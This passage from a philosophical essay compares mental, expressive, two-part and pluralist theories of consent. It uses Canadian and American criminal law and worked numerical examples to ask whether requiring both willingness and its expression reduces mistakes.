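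Dougherty describes two ways the law could reflect the difference. It could leave Sid's conduct out of the criminal law, just as it does not normally make breaking a promise a crime. Or it could create two offences, with a heavier penalty for sex without "mental consent" (willingness) than for sex without "behavioural consent" (agreement communicated in words or actions). Dougherty does not choose between these options, and adds that a single offence with different punishments might do just as well.

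The next table shows which offence would cover each combination. To be guilty, the accused would presumably also need a guilty mind.

| | She has communicated agreement | She has not communicated agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **She is willing** | Neither | The lesser offence |
| **She is unwilling** | The graver offence | Both |

Alexander and colleagues' charge of equal blame depends on the premise that everyone who knowingly acts without consent is equally culpable. A two-part theorist has no reason to accept that premise.

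The drawback of this answer is that neither of the two offences uses a two-part definition of consent. One depends only on willingness and the other only on communication, so the law could do everything Dougherty describes without requiring both together. He also concedes that the most serious sexual offences occur only when someone is unwilling. He says it follows that two familiar slogans cannot both be true in the same sense of "consent". One is that consent has to be affirmative, meaning that a person must clearly express it, and the other is that sex without consent is always rape.

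Dougherty accepts that criminal law and ethics may need different conceptions of consent. Criminal lawyers want to know what must be missing for the most serious offence to occur, and moral philosophers what must be missing for an act to be impermissible. The two-part theory could still be right about when an act is permissible. On that theory, Sid may go ahead only if Sara is willing and has shown it, even though her unwillingness would be a far more serious obstacle than her silence.

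A two-part theorist might reply that there is only one wrong, acting without consent, rather than a separate wrong for each half of the theory. That wrong is worse when the person is also unwilling, just as taking someone's bicycle is worse if she needs it to get to work. This reply is coherent, but the theorist then has to say what is wrong with Sid's act once we set unwillingness aside. The obvious candidate is disrespect, which is close to what Westen calls a dignitary harm. But Sid does not believe that Sara is unwilling and go ahead anyway. He may have been careless, but the mental theorist can also criticise him for that.

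So the reply defends the two-part theory against the objection but gives us no reason to believe the theory. Dougherty claims only that comparing the seriousness of the two cases does not show whether Sid's act was permissible, which is what he and his opponents disagree about.

### Punishing people who have done no sexual wrong

Ferzan objects to the effects of writing an expression requirement into criminal law. If a statute says that only a yes counts as consent, the accused can argue that the other person said yes, but not that he reasonably believed she was willing. Ferzan thinks such a statute can amount to strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Requiring the accused to have known that he had not received a yes does not solve the problem. In her comparison, someone who possesses a piece of cheesecake on purpose is not culpable unless there is something wrong with possessing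 cheesecake.

Many laws forbid conduct that is sometimes harmless. A driver must wait at a red light even when she can see that no other car is coming. Ferzan accepts this rule because everyone already knows what a red light means. She thinks a law requiring a yes would be an attempt to create a new shared meaning, and would punish people who had relied on the old one. In her view, the wrong that matters is acting without the other person's willingness. These people would not have done that, and we would be punishing them to improve how others communicate. She considers this less of a problem for universities, which can more easily tell students about a new rule.

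Her objection applies to Dougherty's lesser offence as well as to a single offence that treats everyone alike. Under his scheme, Sid would receive a lighter punishment, but a court could still convict him even though Sara was willing. Ferzan suggests a compromise in which the accused has a defence if he honestly, or perhaps honestly and reasonably, believed that the other person acquiesced. Sid would then have a good chance of acquittal.

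However, calling Sid innocent assumes that he did nothing wrong by acting without any expression from Sara. If the two-part theory is correct, he did something wrong, although he may not deserve punishment. Ferzan's objection is therefore a better reason for caution about legislation than for accepting the mental view. A legislator who is unsure which theory is right should hesitate to imprison people for conduct that may have wronged nobody.

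In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty (2018) defends expression rules in a way that a mental theorist can accept. He argues that people have a duty to take adequate steps to find out whether a sexual partner is willing, and that failing to do so can be wrong in itself. If a clear expression is the only adequate evidence, a rule that requires one punishes people for failing in this duty. This is a good answer to the charge that such rules punish the innocent, but it does not support the two-part theory, because the law could require expression for this reason even if consent were purely mental.

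### Using attempt liability

If the law defines consent as willingness, it may seem unable to punish someone who does not care whether the other person is willing, when that person happens to be willing. Hurd and Ferzan think the law of attempts already covers this case. Ferzan mentions *Bink*, a New York case much like Westen's story of Mark. A prisoner who had complained that another inmate was forcing him into sexual acts asked the police to watch the next incident, and the court held that the prisoner's choice to go through with it ruled out a conviction for rape. Ferzan would convict the other inmate of an attempt, the same verdict that Westen reaches for Mark's partner under an attitudinal definition.

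The case is harder if Ben is reckless. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that Ruth would object, and takes the car hoping that she wouldn't. If she is willing, is he guilty of attempting to take it without consent? He intends to take the car, but not against her will, and would be pleased to learn that she didn't mind. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can attempt a crime of recklessness, since an attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime.

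Hurd thinks it is enough for a criminal attempt that a person intends to do something while aware that the circumstances may make it criminal. If a man has sex with a willing woman, knowing that he has no adequate evidence of her willingness, Hurd would therefore convict him of attempted reckless rape at most. If courts rejected this view of attempts, the mental theorist would need a separate offence of taking such risks to fill the gap in the criminal law. Adding that offence would not require us to change what we mean by consent.

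Attempt liability would not cover everyone who acts without an expression of consent. Sid is not aware of a serious risk that Sara is unwilling, so he does not meet Hurd's condition. A mental theorist may accept this result, because on the mental view Sid neither wronged Sara nor knowingly risked violating her rights.

Ferzan believes that the law should punish attempts as severely as completed crimes, so the choice between the two may not affect the sentence. But it does affect what the offender owes the other person. If Ben only attempted to wrong Ruth, she can think much less of him, but on the mental view she has no claim to compensation for the drive. If he took the car without her consent, she may have one. Compensation is therefore the practical difference that remains between the theories when the same people are blameworthy on both.

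### How Canadian law divides the two requirements

Canadian criminal law uses both willingness and communication, but assigns them to different parts of the offence. The leading judgment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999). A man interviewed a 17-year-old in his van for a job, then invited her into his trailer to see his work and made repeated sexual advances. She said no each time, but was frightened and tried to hide it. The trial judge believed she had not wanted the man to touch her, but acquitted him because her behaviour, in the judge's view, amounted to "implied consent". The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and entered a conviction.

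Criminal lawyers distinguish the prohibited act, or *actus reus*, from the guilty mind, or *mens rea*. For the prohibited act, the court held that only the complainant's state of mind at the time determines whether she consented. Her words and behaviour are evidence of that state. If the judge believes that she was unwilling, she did not consent, however strongly her behaviour suggested that she did. The accused's impression of her is irrelevant at this stage. The court based this rule on each person's right to control who touches her body.

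The court gives "consent" a different meaning when it considers the guilty mind. An accused person can argue that he honestly but mistakenly believed that the complainant consented, but he must have believed that she had communicated her agreement by words or conduct. Believing that she secretly wanted him to touch her is no defence. The court insisted that judges treat the two questions separately. The main possibilities are as follows, assuming nobody is under threat and the accused knows what the other person has or has not communicated.

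| Facts about the complainant | Prohibited act? | Can the accused claim a mistaken belief in consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Willing, communicated agreement | No | Not needed |
| Willing, did not communicate | No | Not needed |
| Unwilling, communicated agreement | Yes | Yes, if he honestly believed the agreement was real |
| Unwilling, did not communicate | Yes | No |

The second row shows why this is not a two-part theory. Since Sara was willing, Sid did not commit the prohibited act. The third and fourth rows show why communication still matters a great deal. If Sara had been unwilling, Sid could not have defended himself by saying he assumed she would speak up.

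Mental theorists want something close to this, but they would ask what Sid believed about Sara's willingness and how good his reasons were. Under *Ewanchuk*, even a well-founded belief that she was willing does not help him if he knows that she has communicated nothing. Ferzan's worry about punishing people without fault might therefore arise here too, though only when the other person was unwilling. The Canadian code also denies the defence to someone who did not take reasonable steps, in the circumstances he knew about, to find out whether the other person was consenting. Canadian law thus gives people a strong reason to ask without treating the answer as part of consent.

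The court also looked to the complainant's mind when considering whether her choice was free. If she gives in because she honestly fears violence, the law treats her as not consenting, even if her fear is unreasonable and she never shows it. This fits Westen's observation that an attitudinal definition depends on how free a person really is.

Later courts have kept the division. The New Brunswick Court of Appeal (2020) allowed an appeal because the trial judge had combined the two questions. He should first have decided whether the prosecution had proved that the complainant did not consent, and only then considered whether the accused mistakenly believed she had communicated consent. The Supreme Court of Canada (2022) heard a case about a man who ignored a condition that the complainant had set. It used her testimony that she had told him about the condition to help answer the first question,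 as evidence that she was subjectively unwilling.

### The American Law Institute's change of definition

The American Law Institute considered something close to Dougherty's two offences when it revised the sexual offences in its Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states. Ferzan quotes a 2015 draft that defined consent as "positive agreement, communicated by either words or actions". The drafters said subjective intentions were hard to establish and that they wanted to encourage frank communication. Sex after a refusal would have been a felony, and sex without a communicated yes would have been a misdemeanour, which Dougherty says would have carried a maximum sentence of one year.

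In 2016 the institute rejected this definition and the misdemeanour that depended on it. It redefined consent as a person's "willingness to engage in a specific act", which makes communication relevant only as evidence of willingness. Dougherty described the definition the same way in 2019. By then, affirmative consent rules were common at American universities, but only a few states, including Wisconsin and Vermont, had written them into their rape laws.

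The drafters' reasons for requiring communication give little support to the view that consent must be expressed, because a legislature could want clearer evidence and better habits even if consent were purely mental. The institute's decision to drop the requirement gives equally little support to the mental view, since the institute could have accepted that Sid wronged Sara and still thought that a year in prison was too much.

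## The objection that willingness and expression are separate reasons

Keiser agrees with two-part theorists that willingness and expression both affect what Ben may do, but denies that they are two parts of one thing. In her view, Ruth could have two separate complaints if Ben takes her car. One is that she did not want him to take it, and the other is that he took it without good enough reason to think she was willing. Ruth's willingness removes the first complaint, and expressing it can remove the second.

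### Two wrongs and two permissions

The argument runs as follows.

1. Acting against someone's will can wrong her.
2. Running an unjustified risk of wronging someone can also wrong her, even if she turns out to be willing.
3. Willingness prevents the first wrong.
4. Expression can prevent the second, by giving the other person good evidence of willingness.
5. So each can release someone from a duty, which is what consent does.
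6. But neither is always enough for permission, because the other wrong may remain.
7. So neither of them is "the" consent.

For illustration, Keiser counts someone as willing if she is not opposed to the act, but readers can substitute any attitude they prefer. The first step requires only one act that wrongs the person it is done to if she lacks a particular attitude. Keiser's main example is sex.

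To support the second step, she follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman. It is wrong to fire at random into a crowd, even if the bullets hit nobody, or to blow up a building without checking whether anyone is inside, even if it is empty. People with very different moral theories can accept this, some because they think running such a risk is bad in itself, and others because they think what we may do depends on our evidence.

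The fourth step is plausible because people who barely know each other usually cannot tell what the other wants without an outward sign. Expression matters here only because unwanted acts matter. But if risking an unwanted act is itself a wrong, Ben can wrong Ruth by taking her car on a guess, even though she was willing.

### Whether the risk wrongs Ruth

If Ben is merely culpable for taking the risk, as Alexander and colleagues claim, the second step fails. Keiser accepts their distinction between wrong and culpability, but replies that what makes someone culpable in relation to one wrong can also make them guilty of another. On Keiser's view, Ben has not taken the car against Ruth's will, but he has committed a different wrong by running an unjustified risk of doing so.

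A mental theorist might concede that this is wrong but deny that it wrongs Ruth in particular. Consent removes duties that we owe to a particular person, so if Ben did not owe the duty to avoid such risks to anyone in particular, an expression that removed it would not be functioning as consent. Keiser answers with a test from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If someone violates a duty he owes you, you can legitimately blame him and hold him to account. If someone fires a partly loaded gun at your head without knowing whether the next chamber holds a bullet, you can hold him to account even if the chamber is empty.

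The risk in both the car case and the gun case depends on what the person acting had reason to believe. Ruth was not free of risk just because she had already decided to lend the car, just as the gun was not free of risk because its chamber happened to be empty.

The test is less decisive than it looks. If a colleague puts sugar in your coffee, thinking it is poison, you can blame him, but a mental theorist will say that he is culpable for an attempt and has not wronged you. A better test would be a case in which someone disregards another person's will and is not culpable, but still owes her something. Renzo offers one by changing the story of the estranged son so that he takes the parent's money to prevent a moral tragedy and isn't culpable. The son still disregards whether the parent agreed, so the consent is defective in Renzo's sense and the son may owe amends. This is a good reason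 to doubt that culpability explains everything. But defective consent leaves the parent with no claim to those amends, whereas Keiser needs a duty owed to the person at risk.

The second step is still believable when the stakes are high. If a surgeon operates on a patient after only guessing that she is willing, she has a complaint that a stranger who reads about it does not have, even if the guess was right. Keiser claims only that some risks wrong people in this way. Taking a flatmate's car for an hour on a similar guess may not wrong the flatmate.

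A more serious difficulty is that Ruth may not herself give the second permission. Keiser argues against views on which Ben's beliefs or evidence determine what he may do. On such views, Ruth can influence his evidence but does not settle what he may do, so the change is not an exercise of her agency. Yet expression seems to work this way on Keiser's own account, since Ruth's "yes" removes the risk by improving Ben's evidence. If he doesn't hear it, he is still guessing, and if he learns from another source that she is willing, he no longer needs her "yes".

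Keiser can reply that when Ben does hear Ruth, she has done something that concerns the loan and releases him from a duty. This is true, but it makes the second permission depend on uptake, and it makes expression look like one source of evidence among several. Mental theorists have always held a similar view of expression. The main difference is that Keiser thinks acting without the evidence can be a wrong.

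### One name for two mechanisms

Keiser makes two objections to the two-part theory, which she calls the hybrid view. The first is that it treats willingness and expression as combining to produce a single power. She thinks each already gives us a moral reason, and that combining them adds these reasons together without creating a new one, so treating consent as one thing hides how it works.

A two-part theorist could answer that a single status often has requirements with different purposes. To get a driving licence, for example, you may have to pass both an eyesight test and a test on the rules of the road, which guard against different dangers. Keiser could reply that passing the eyesight test alone gives you no right to drive, whereas Ruth's willingness removes one of her complaints even if she doesn't express it.

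This reply has some force because it explains why Sid's act is less serious than acting against another person's will without evidence that she is willing. Acting that way involves two wrongs, whereas Sid, whose shy partner was willing, commits at most one. Dougherty also thinks that Sid's act is less serious, but he has to add this to his two-part theory as a separate claim.

The theorist could accept that there are two complaints and use the word "consent" only for what removes both. Keiser considers a similar move by mental theorists, who might call willingness "consent" and treat the risk as an independent objection, like the harm that adultery does to a third party. She thinks this begs the question, because people use the word for willingness and for expression, and each does what we expect consent to do. But if ordinary usage is this loose, it doesn't rule out reserving the word for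 the combination, so the first charge is partly about terminology.

Consent can also be a single thing even if its requirements vary. Räty (2024) argues in *The Value of Uptake* that consent is unified by what it does, which is to release people from obligations. What someone must do to release another person can still depend on their relationship, the risks and how stringent the obligation is. This view is an alternative to pluralism, but it is awkward for two-part theorists who want the same two requirements in every case.

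### The long-term partner

The second charge is that the two-part theory is too strong. Mona and Lisa are long-term partners who trust each other. Lisa sleeps through her alarm one morning, and Mona wakes her with a kiss, which Lisa is happy about. Lisa has given no sign that she is willing to be kissed, but Mona knows her well enough to be confident that she is. The two-part theory implies that Mona has wronged Lisa. According to Keiser, she has not, because she has neither acted against Lisa's will nor run an unjustified risk of doing so.

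A theorist who thinks willingness requires a decision might object that Lisa can't decide anything while she is asleep. Keiser assumes that people keep their preferences when they sleep, but adds that we can imagine Lisa is pretending to sleep, which removes the objection.

The theorist might instead say that Lisa has already expressed her willingness through years of living with Mona. Keiser replies that agreeing once does not amount to agreeing on every later occasion, since circumstances and preferences change. Keiser is right that a pattern of agreement isn't enough. If Ruth has said yes on ten Saturdays, Ben does not yet have her permission for the eleventh. But people can also give permission for an indefinite future. In an example from Räty, Robbie gives Fernanda, whom he has been dating for a few months, a key to his flat and tells her to come and go as she pleases, so she doesn't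 have to ask each time. If Lisa once told Mona something similar about waking her, and is still willing, the two-part theorist can agree that Mona did nothing wrong.

Räty also thinks that close relationships come with permissions. For example, friends may usually put a hand on each other's shoulder in a way that strangers may not. Perhaps Mona's relationship with Lisa already permits the kiss, so she needs no new consent.

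These replies probably cover most real couples, but not every version of the case. Suppose Mona has never woken Lisa this way, they have never discussed it, and Mona is relying on how Lisa usually responds to affection. It is still hard to believe that Mona wrongs Lisa. The theorist could insist that Lisa's earlier behaviour expressed her willingness, but Lisa never intended it to show that she would permit this, so the matching condition, which excludes accidental expressions of willingness, would exclude it too.

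Renzo's objection to relying on predictions suggests a different answer, since Mona would have expected Lisa to welcome the kiss even if Lisa had decided against it. The objection holds even if predictions would be more accurate in the long run, because people's autonomy should be respected and not just promoted. When someone cannot give consent, acting on a reasonable expectation may still be permissible, but that does not make the act consensual. A two-part theorist could likewise say that the kiss was permissible but not consensual. However, if Lisa had secretly been unwilling, Mona would have wronged her, though perhaps blamelessly. Lisa's willingness therefore seems to play the role of consent, since it determines whether Mona wronged her.

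The theorist might reply that small matters require less expression. Dougherty already relaxes his requirement when the stakes are low, but he still requires public behaviour, and Lisa has done nothing. If the theorist requires no behaviour, she accepts that willingness is sometimes enough. The obvious reason for relaxing the rule is that the risk is acceptable, which is also Keiser's reason. A stranger on a train would need a clear invitation before kissing someone, partly because he is much more likely to be wrong about whether the kiss is welcome.

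The second charge therefore succeeds against a theory that requires both willingness and its expression for all consent. A theorist could still defend both requirements for surgery, sex and other serious matters.

### Where the verdicts differ when the stakes are high

Suppose a surgeon performs a non-essential operation. The table compares pluralism with a version of the two-part theory that does not require uptake and recognises no separate duty to avoid risk.

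| What happens | Two-part theory | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| She is willing and signs a form, which he reads | No wrong | No wrong |
| She is willing but gives no sign, and he guesses | Wrong, because she has not consented | Wrong, because of the risk |
| She is willing but gives no sign, and a reliable device tells him that she has waived her objection | Wrong, because she has not consented | No wrong, if the evidence is good enough |
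| She is willing and signs a form, but he operates without knowing this | No wrong | Wrong, because of the risk |
| She is unwilling but signs the wrong form, and he has no reason to suspect a mistake | Wrong, though not culpable | Wrong, though not culpable |

The theories reach the same verdict in three of the five cases, though they give different reasons for it in the second. The device in the third case comes from Renzo. Without such a device, a surgeon will rarely have good enough evidence that a patient who has given no sign is willing. Keiser claims only that the evidence must sometimes come from the person's behaviour, but notes that others think it must always do so in the case of sex. If the same is true of surgery, the third case will never arise in practice.

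In the fourth case, pluralism is the stricter theory. A two-part theorist will probably want to condemn this surgeon too, and can do so by adding a duty to check for consent. But if the surgeon owes that duty to the patient, the theorist has accepted Keiser's second step and disagrees only about whether to call the permission it concerns "consent". So for serious matters, the theories differ mainly in how they explain the same verdicts.

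### Bolinger's account of moral risk

Bolinger also starts from risk, but argues that communication has to do more than reduce it. She imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible only if the patient actually wants it. Arnold asks Beth, a surgeon, to perform one that would probably improve his life but isn't necessary. He may be insincere, or he may discover partway through that he did not want it after all. Beth would then have wronged him, and might owe him compensation. Anything he says in advance can make this less likely but can't rule it out. Beth would wrong nobody by declining, so she might reasonably do so, and Arnold would be left without a surgeon.

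Consent solves the problem by letting Arnold take responsibility for the risk. Once he consents, Beth does not wrong him even if he was mistaken about what he wanted. But Bolinger thinks the problem returns if consent requires an inner state, because Arnold could sign the form and say the right words without being in that state. She calls this "normative opacity", meaning that Beth cannot track the facts that determine what she may do. Beth can make sure that she is not to blame and still wrong him.

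Bolinger's solution is a convention under which communicating consent is one way of giving it. On this view, Ruth's "yes" gives Ben permission whether or not she means it, rather than only making it likely that he has permission. To keep people from consenting too easily, the convention requires that members of the community generally know that the behaviour communicates consent and that they can avoid it without undue burden. If Adele wanders into an auction and raises her hand, not knowing that this counts as a bid, the auctioneer may record a bid unless he can tell that she has misunderstood.

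Context can also cancel the signal. A tornado siren does not warn of a tornado during an announced test. Similarly, Ruth's "yes" gives Ben no permission if she takes it back before he acts, or if his best evidence is that she doesn't mean it.

The behaviour must be easier to avoid when more is at stake. Bolinger thinks that people can accidentally consent to lending a car much more easily than to surgery. A society also cannot make failure to resist count as consent to sex, since resisting may be difficult and dangerous.

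Bolinger's account gives the consent-giver's own behaviour a special role that it lacks in Keiser's. Keiser holds that Ben needs good enough evidence, and Ruth's words are one way to get it. On Bolinger's account, evidence from elsewhere may make Ben's mistake rational and blameless, but he must still bear the burden of it. That burden falls on Ruth only if she caused the mistake by doing something that she could have avoided and that everyone knows to be a sign of consent. This is a good reason to treat her words differently from a friend's report. But it supports the claim that her words are enough for consent, which a two-part theorist denies, and does not show that they are necessary.

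The argument also provides less certainty than it is meant to. Suppose Ruth's brother has secretly threatened her to make her lend Ben the car. Bolinger discusses threats made by the consent-receiver, who knows about them and so cannot rely on the "yes", but Ben knows nothing of the brother's threat. If the threat invalidates Ruth's consent, Ben still risks wronging her without being able to tell, even though her inner willingness no longer matters. If it doesn't, Ruth loses a right because of pressure she could not safely resist. We accept small risks of wronging people whenever we drive, so perhaps Beth can accept the small chance that a signed form is insincere.

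A mental theorist could also hold Ruth responsible for her careless "yes" without saying that she consented. Bolinger objects that Ben would then receive a consent-based permission that nobody had given. But the theorist need only say that Ruth has lost her claim to compensation, not that Ben has permission. Bolinger would find this unsatisfactory because conscientious people want to avoid wronging others, not just to escape the consequences of doing so.

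### The two disputed cells

Keiser calls Bolinger's definition a disjunctive version of the hybrid view because it joins two clauses with "or", one for the core account of consent and one for communicating it. Keiser thinks the definition is too weak, because satisfying either clause could create a permission while one of the two wrongs Keiser identifies remained. Renzo instead groups Bolinger with writers who think that certain communicative exchanges amount to consent whatever anyone's state of mind, which describes Bolinger's second clause well but leaves out the first.

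Bolinger, however, thinks the two clauses describe two ways of using a single power, so she is not a pluralist. She thinks the same interest justifies both, namely our interest in being able to give permissions that others can rely on.

The table applies the three positions to Ruth and Ben, using the version of Bolinger's account with a mental core.

| | Ruth is willing but says nothing | Ruth says yes but is unwilling |
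|---|---|---|
| **Two-part theory** | Ben wrongs her, however good his evidence | Ben wrongs her, but is not to blame |
| **Keiser's pluralism** | Ben wrongs her only if he runs an unjustified risk | Ben wrongs her by acting against her will, but not by taking a risk |
| **Bolinger's account** | Ben has permission | Ben has permission, unless she cancels it or his evidence undermines it |

In the right-hand column, Keiser cautiously sides with the two-part theorist against Bolinger. She says in a footnote that she is less sure that behaviour can give permission without willingness than that willingness can do so without behaviour. The verdict also depends on which attitude counts as willingness. If Ruth said yes without thinking but isn't opposed to the loan, she is willing on Keiser's simple definition, and the case belongs in a different cell.

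In the left-hand column, Keiser sides with Bolinger if Ben has good evidence, and with the two-part theorist if he is guessing and the risk is serious. Keiser's view is more believable than either verdict applied regardless of evidence and risk. It allows Mona to kiss Lisa, and it explains what is wrong with operating on a silent patient. Its drawback is that Ruth's silent decision alone does not settle whether Ben may take the car, which also depends on what he has reason to believe.

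## Whether a second requirement makes mistakes rarer

Whichever theory of consent is right, Ben has to decide whether to take the car without direct access to Ruth's thoughts. A definition of consent determines whether he has her permission, but he also needs a rule for when to go ahead, and that rule can depend only on things he can observe. Adding a requirement to the definition has quite different effects from adding one to the rule, so a second requirement may not protect Ruth better.

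A theorist's definition of consent does not determine the rule she gives people to follow. A mental theorist can tell Ben never to take the car without a yes, because a yes is good evidence of willingness. A two-part theorist requires both willingness and a yes, but Ben cannot check for willingness directly. He can treat the yes as evidence of it, or he can look for more evidence, such as a prediction based on Ruth's habits. He makes two separate checks only if he looks for the extra evidence.

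### Counting consent in a constructed example

The following figures are invented. Suppose people make 10,000 requests to borrow a car. The owner is willing in 7,000 cases and unwilling in 3,000. Of the willing owners, 95% say yes and the rest never get round to answering. Of the unwilling owners, 10% say yes, perhaps because they misheard the question or were distracted.

| | Says yes | Does not say yes | Total |
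|---|---|---|---|
| **Willing** | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| **Unwilling** | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

On the mental view, consent is absent in 3,000 cases, and on the expressive view in 3,050. If consent requires both willingness and expression, it is absent in 3,350 cases. If either is enough, it is absent in 2,700.

Requiring both willingness and expression leaves 3,350 cases without consent, only 350 more than the mental view, because people who are willing usually say so. If the 3,000 unwilling owners and the 3,050 who don't say yes were different people, requiring both would rule out consent in about twice as many cases as either requirement alone, but 2,700 owners belong to both groups. If 69.5% of the willing and 69.5% of the unwilling said yes, requiring both would leave 5,135 cases without consent.

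None of these totals is a count of mistakes. The 350 silent but willing owners did not consent if the two-part theory is true, but they did if the mental view is true. We cannot find out which definition is correct by seeing which one produces more consent.

### Unwanted acts and missed acts

A rule, by contrast, can lead Ben to make mistakes. He commits an unwanted act if he takes the car when its owner is unwilling, and he misses an act if he leaves the car when its owner is willing. Missing an act usually wrongs nobody, but it can still be a loss, as it is for Bolinger's Arnold if no surgeon will operate on him.

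The borrowers could also consult a predictor, such as a mutual friend or a statistical model, that classifies 90% of the willing owners and 15% of the unwilling ones as willing. The table compares four rules that Ben and the other borrowers might follow. The last two rows assume that the errors are independent given the owner's attitude, which means that the predictor is as likely to be wrong about unwilling owners who say yes as about other unwilling owners, and similarly for willing owners.

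| When borrowers take the car | Unwanted acts | Missed acts | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner says yes | 300 | 350 | 650 |
| The predictor judges her willing | 450 | 700 | 1,150 |
| Both | 45 | 1,015 | 1,060 |
| Either | 705 | 35 | 740 |

Doctors face the same problem when they combine two tests for a disease. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) sets out the arithmetic. If both tests must be positive, we multiply their rates. An unwilling owner has a 10% chance of saying yes and a 15% chance of misleading the predictor, so she has a 1.5% chance of doing both, which gives 45 unwanted acts. A willing owner passes both checks 85.5% of the time (95% of 90%), so borrowers miss the other 14.5%, or 1,015 acts.

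Acting on the prediction alone is worse than acting on a yes alone in both respects. Of the 350 willing owners who never answered, the predictor correctly classifies 315 as willing, and borrowers take their cars. These owners don't mind, but two-part theorists will object because their theory implies that the borrowers wronged them, which the table doesn't count.

Compared with acting on a yes alone, requiring both prevents 255 unwanted acts but causes 665 more missed ones, so it is better only if an unwanted act is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a missed one (665 divided by 255). For an hour's loan of a car, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, in which case acting on a yes alone is better. For an operation the patient could do without, an unwanted act might be twenty times as bad, which would make requiring both clearly better. Acting on either sign is better than waiting for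 a yes only if an unwanted act is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a missed one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach in medicine, where tests are chosen by weighing how bad each possible error would be.

An unwanted act wrongs someone and a missed act usually does not, so some people will object to weighing one against the other. But if avoiding unwanted acts took absolute priority, the best rule would be never to borrow anything, which causes no unwanted acts and 7,000 missed ones. Anyone who thinks borrowers may sometimes rely on a yes already accepts a small risk of acting against someone's will for the sake of acts that people welcome.

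The figure of 2.6 also depends on how many owners are willing, because a second check is more useful when most people are unwilling. If only 3,000 were willing and 7,000 were not, requiring both would prevent 595 unwanted acts and cause 285 more wanted acts to be missed. It would then be the better rule even if an unwanted act were only half as bad as missing a wanted one.

The same consideration affects what we can infer from silence. Under an opt-out system of organ donation, doctors may treat people who never objected as donors. *'Take my kidneys but not my corneas'* argues that silence is good evidence of willingness only if most people favour donating the organ in question. If only a slight majority does, a person may just as well have stayed silent because they didn't know the law or hadn't got round to objecting.

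Even a rule that makes few mistakes may fail to secure consent. Gill, in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, defends presumed consent against the objection that it would take organs from some people who did not want to give them. MacKay (2015), in *Opt-out and consent*, replies that opt-out systems do not respect autonomy because they do not secure actual consent, but allows that other considerations might justify them.

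### When both checks fail together

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent given the owner's attitude. This requires that the predictor does no worse with unwilling owners who say yes than with unwilling owners who don't. Across all owners, a yes and a favourable prediction are still related, because both usually reflect willingness. In the example, they occur together in 6,030 of the 10,000 cases, far more often than they would by chance.

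At the other extreme, the errors overlap as much as possible. The predictor then misjudges every unwilling owner who says yes, so requiring both checks prevents none of the 300 unwanted acts and gives Ruth no extra protection. The predictor also misjudges all 350 willing owners who never answer and another 350 who say yes, so borrowers miss 700 acts, twice as many as if they relied on a yes alone. Fanshawe and colleagues report a similar result for medicine, where an additional test can make a sequence of tests worse overall.

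Most real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. A study of tests for a disease in sheep, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, gives a formula for them. Instead of just multiplying the two rates, we add a covariance, a number that measures how much more often the two results occur together than they would if they were independent. For unwilling owners, the chance of passing both checks is

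0.10 × 0.15 + *c*,

where *c* is 0 if the errors are independent and 0.085 if they overlap fully. For willing owners, it is 0.95 × 0.90 plus a covariance between 0 and 0.045. The table increases both covariances in equal steps.

| Overlap of errors | Unwanted acts | Missed acts | How much worse an unwanted act must be for requiring both to beat a yes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1,015 | More than 2.6 times |
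| One third of the maximum | 130 | 910 | More than 3.3 times |
| Two thirds of the maximum | 215 | 805 | More than 5.4 times |
| Full | 300 | 700 | No amount is enough |

Overlap is harmful among the unwilling but helpful among the willing. If the predictor mostly misjudges willing people who would not say yes anyway, it turns away fewer of those who do. The worst combination, full overlap among the unwilling and none among the willing, gives 300 unwanted acts and 1,015 missed ones.

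The yes and the prediction tend to be wrong together when they rest on the same information. Suppose Ben tells Ruth that he needs the car for a quick trip to the shops, but he means to drive to the coast and come back on Sunday. Ruth says yes. Ben also asks her sister, who knows her well, whether Ruth would mind him taking the car to the shops, and her sister says she wouldn't. Both answers are accurate about a trip to the shops, but Ruth is unwilling for him to drive to the coast. Here we drop the assumption that Ruth knows what she needs to know. Her sister's answer adds nothing, because both answers rest on the same misleading description.

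A predictor can also learn to repeat Ruth's mistakes. If she often says yes without listening, and the predictor treats each past yes as a sign of willingness, it will predict that she is willing exactly when she isn't paying attention. Böttcher and colleagues suggest that medical tests may be roughly independent when they assess different aspects of a disease, such as fever and loss of taste. Similarly, Ruth's sister would be a better check if she knew that Ruth needed the car on Saturday night, because she would not be relying on Ben's description or Ruth's past answers.

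Research on language models suggests that even separately built predictors may share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that two models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are generally accurate. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. We can't apply this figure directly to consent. If the only possible answers are "willing" and "unwilling", two predictors that are both wrong will always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong at the same time.

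In the Colombian test, a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Weaker models may have outvoted the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall. Still, Ben should not treat agreement among several predictors as independent confirmation of Ruth's willingness.

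Ben may do better to ask Ruth again. Bolinger holds that if a mistake would be serious and would mainly harm the consent-giver, the consent-receiver should look for confirmation, and may not rely on a weak signal when a much stronger one is easily available. Ben could remove the misleading description by asking whether Ruth minds him taking the car to the coast until Sunday. Suppose, again with invented figures, that borrowers ask a clearer question of everyone who has said yes, and that 98% of the willing owners and 20% of the unwilling ones say yes again. That would leave 60 unwanted acts and 483 missed ones. This second check would prevent almost as many unwanted acts as an independent predictor would, and cause far fewer missed ones.

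### Control over one's own consent

The number of mistakes does not measure how much control Ruth has over them. In *Consent to Sexual Relations*, Wertheimer describes two ways of respecting someone's autonomy. We respect her negative autonomy by forbidding others to act without her competent, informed and voluntary consent, and her positive autonomy by enabling her to permit what they do. He thinks we cannot maximise both. High standards for valid consent protect people from others, but may also prevent someone with a learning disability from having an intimate relationship she wants.

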